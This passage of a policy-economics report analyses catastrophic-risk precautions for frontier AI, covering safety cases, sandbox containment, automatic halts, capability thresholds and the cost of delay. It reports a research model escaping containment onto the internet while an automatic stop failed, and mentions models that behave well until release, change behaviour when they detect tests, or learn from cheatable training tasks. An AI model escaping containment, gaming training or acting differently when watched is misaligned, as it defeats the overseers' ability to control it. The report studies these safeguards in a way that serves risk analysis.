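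William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under restrictive conditions, namely that the tail is fat and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. People with such preferences would pay nearly everything to remove even a tiny chance of ruin, yet governments spend modestly on looking for asteroids. Weitzman accepted that a calculation needs an upper limit on the loss, but he pointed out that the answer then depends heavily on the limit chosen.

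Nordhaus is right about the theorem's scope. An infinite loss would also be useless for choosing between policies, since cutting its chance from 10% to 1% would look no better than cutting it to 9%. In the first example, the benefit already has a floor, because the most that can be lost is 33.3v. But Weitzman's warning still applies to finite losses, where most of the expected loss can come from outcomes that nobody has data on.

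### What a precaution can change

Precautions against a jump have to be in place beforehand, but they differ in what they change. In the 2014 version of their paper, Martin and Pindyck mention surveillance against nuclear terrorism, vaccine technology and levees. Surveillance makes an attack less likely, while vaccines limit the damage from a virus that has already appeared.

If each event destroys a fraction ℓ of the remaining value, the present value becomes v/(r + hℓ). The formula allows a direct comparison, again at a 2% discount rate.

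| Measure | What changes | Present value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% hazard, permanent total loss | 33.3v |
| Lower the hazard | 0.5% hazard, permanent total loss | 40v |
| Cap the loss | 1% hazard, each event destroys half | 40v |
| Fund the response in advance | 1% hazard, full recovery after ten years | 45.8v |

Halving the damage is worth exactly as much as halving the hazard. Preparing to recover can be worth more than either, provided that the money doesn't arrive late, as the pandemic bond payouts did. It doesn't help against extinction, because recovery is then impossible.

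People can also divide one large step into smaller, reversible ones. Suppose a product has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would ruin everyone who uses it. If the company releases it to everyone at once, the expected loss is 10% of users. If the company tries it on 1% of users first, and the flaw has a 70% chance of appearing there, the expected loss falls to about 3.1%. This gain depends entirely on the flaw appearing in the trial, so the trial gives no protection against a flaw that stays hidden until the full release, as it would in an AI system that deliberately behaved well until then.

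AI developers use versions of all of these. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk from AI depends on how people build and govern it, and rejects the comparison to a dice roll with a fixed chance of disaster. In this report's terms, h is a choice. Preparing defenses is a way to cap the loss. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period when AI can help people find and fix weak software before attackers have equally good tools. Governments would have to pay for that work before the attacks, and some of it would protect against ordinary criminals even if the feared attacks never came.

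### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity's risk is acceptable, made before the activity proceeds. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable AI systems use it to explain why a system is safe enough to build or release. The method suits jump risks because the developer must justify proceeding with more than the absence of accidents so far.

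OpenAI's September guidelines call for safety documentation before frontier training continues. OpenAI published them eight days after one of its research models reached the internet. It calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star", so the documents do not yet have to meet that standard.

According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, the documents should explain how the team will keep the model from learning bad behavior, contain it and monitor it. For example, AI agents should look for flawed training tasks that reward cheating, and the team should track whether the model changes its behavior when it recognizes a test. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

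Someone from another team then writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and giving an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI should also have a plan ready to pause every run that relied on the argument, in case a new discovery, such as a security hole, undermines it.

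That last provision is probably the most useful for a jump risk, because it lets a discovery about the hazard stop the activity before any harm occurs. OpenAI's June alarm about agents in a security test was such a discovery, but staff let the test continue.

### Containment and the 35-second halt

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, details the wider system that OpenAI described in November. A model moves from research to use by staff and then to public release, and OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards before each wider group gets access.

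During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment, because it doesn't think alignment methods can yet prevent harm by themselves. Each model works in a restricted environment inside a virtual machine, on a network cut off from the internet. OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the monitor calls the security staff and stops the job.

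A halt caps the loss. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the September escape, the first alert came about 12 minutes after the model's first successful message, but the automatic stop failed and the run lasted another two and a half hours. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's 35-second switch, which also stops a model's output if the control system goes down. If staff had used it when they acknowledged the September alert, the model would have been online for about 16 minutes instead of 162.

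Nearly all of those 16 minutes would have passed before anyone decided to act, so a faster switch would add little. Even in 35 seconds, a large group of agents can do a lot of work. OpenAI mentions using 10,000 agents together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid mathematics, and a group of that size would do about 97 agent-hours of work in that time. A halt also can't recall a message that a model has already sent, or stop a copy running on someone else's computers.

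Containment mostly ends when staff start using a model for their ordinary work, because the model can then reach the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's own source code. OpenAI describes this as a large change in risk and then relies more on the model's alignment, along with filters and monitoring. Once a model passes the review, a judgment about how it will behave therefore replaces a barrier that engineers can test directly. If that judgment is wrong, having few users doesn't limit the damage much, because one employee's model may have access to systems that affect everyone.

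### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is the point at which a model can do something dangerous and its developer is supposed to add safeguards or stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it compared set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards aren't good enough. The policies also call for tests that try to bring out everything a model can do.

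Such a threshold works like the parametric trigger of a hurricane bond, except that it acts before the loss. It suits a jump risk because capability can grow measurably while no harm occurs. The hacking ability of OpenAI's Astra model helped bring about the August pause before any customer had used the model. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the fall OpenAI shelved a planned Astra launch after the model failed the company's own safety tests.

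A developer has to set its capability threshold below the level it considers dangerous, because models keep improving between tests. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates for time horizons, and the developer tests every two months, a model can exceed the threshold by up to 47% before the next test. The threshold should then be about a third below the dangerous level, and lower still if safeguards take time to build. This calculation assumes the developer knows the dangerous level, which is the least certain part of the scheme.

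OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have proposed a broader limit on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limit could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. Reece quotes their reason, which is that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. It would be harder to design a test for this limit than for skill at hacking.

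### What caution costs

Each of these measures can delay something valuable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down, although he also writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later.

The earlier valuation gives a rough limit on how much safety a delay has to buy. Suppose AI would multiply everyone's yearly benefits by m, permanently, but might instead destroy everything. A year's delay costs (m − 1)v. Ruin costs mv/r. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of ruin by more than

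r × (m − 1)/m.

At a discount rate of 2%, a one-year delay has to reduce the risk by one percentage point to be worthwhile if AI would double the benefits, and by 1.8 points if it would multiply them by ten. The required reduction never exceeds two points, however large the benefits. For a 14-day delay, the limit is less than 0.08 points. Someone who cares only about people alive today should use a higher discount rate, because just under 1% of them die each year. This raises the limit for a one-year delay to nearly three points.

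This makes a short delay look like a small sacrifice, but one company's delay may not lower the risk if a less careful rival goes ahead. Amodei thinks stopping altogether would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, then resume slowly if the talks failed. They disagree mainly about what other countries would do, which can't be determined from the formula.

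False alarms are another cost. It makes sense to halt a run if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds the cost of halting divided by the loss it would prevent. If a halt costs $1 million and a real incident would cost $100 million, the threshold is 1%, so the policy would break even if 99 of every 100 halts were unnecessary. Engineers who experience that many false alarms may still doubt the policy, which is a good reason to make halts automatic and easy to reverse. OpenAI's 30-minute rule partly does this by requiring staff to stop a run unless they can show that the alarm is false.

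### Arguments that no accident has tested

Nobody can check a safety case for an unprecedented danger against a record of failures, and caution doesn't remove this weakness. Suppose each of three layers of containment fails once in 100 attempts. If they fail independently, a model gets through all three once in a million attempts. But if there is a 1% chance that the layers share a weakness, so that whatever defeats one defeats them all, the overall chance is about 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument for safety is wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point about rare catastrophes in general in 2010.

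OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make its safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Aircraft engineers know how often a valve fails because they have watched many valves. A developer can test parts of an AI safety case in a similar way, such as by attacking each layer separately or halting runs at random to see whether they stop. Such a drill might well have revealed the faulty automatic stop before September. In an executive order signed that month, California's governor told officials to promote a shutdown switch for frontier models and to check regularly that it works. These tests cannot show that a safety case lists every danger.

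The company that wants to train the model also writes the argument and decides whether to accept it. OpenAI's dissent reports and vetoes help, but the people who write the reports and use the vetoes work for the same company. Suppose there are three reviewers, any one of whom can block a run, and each would block a bad run half the time. Together they stop 87.5% of bad runs if they judge independently, but only 50% if they share the same blind spots. The guidelines also make the senior leader of a run answer for its safety in performance reviews, which gives the leader a reason to prevent incidents and perhaps also to play them down.

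David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in the fall of 2026 because he thought the company was moving too fast to be careful enough. Constantin reports that Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. Nuclear operators also need a license from a regulator outside the electricity business.

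OpenAI accepts much of this criticism. Writing on its behalf, Lehane (2026) says in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and that the United States needs mandatory standards and independent checks. OpenAI has endorsed a California bill that would create a process for approving outside assessors. According to Stan, one bill in Congress would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow or stop a dangerous system, while another would leave that decision to the companies.
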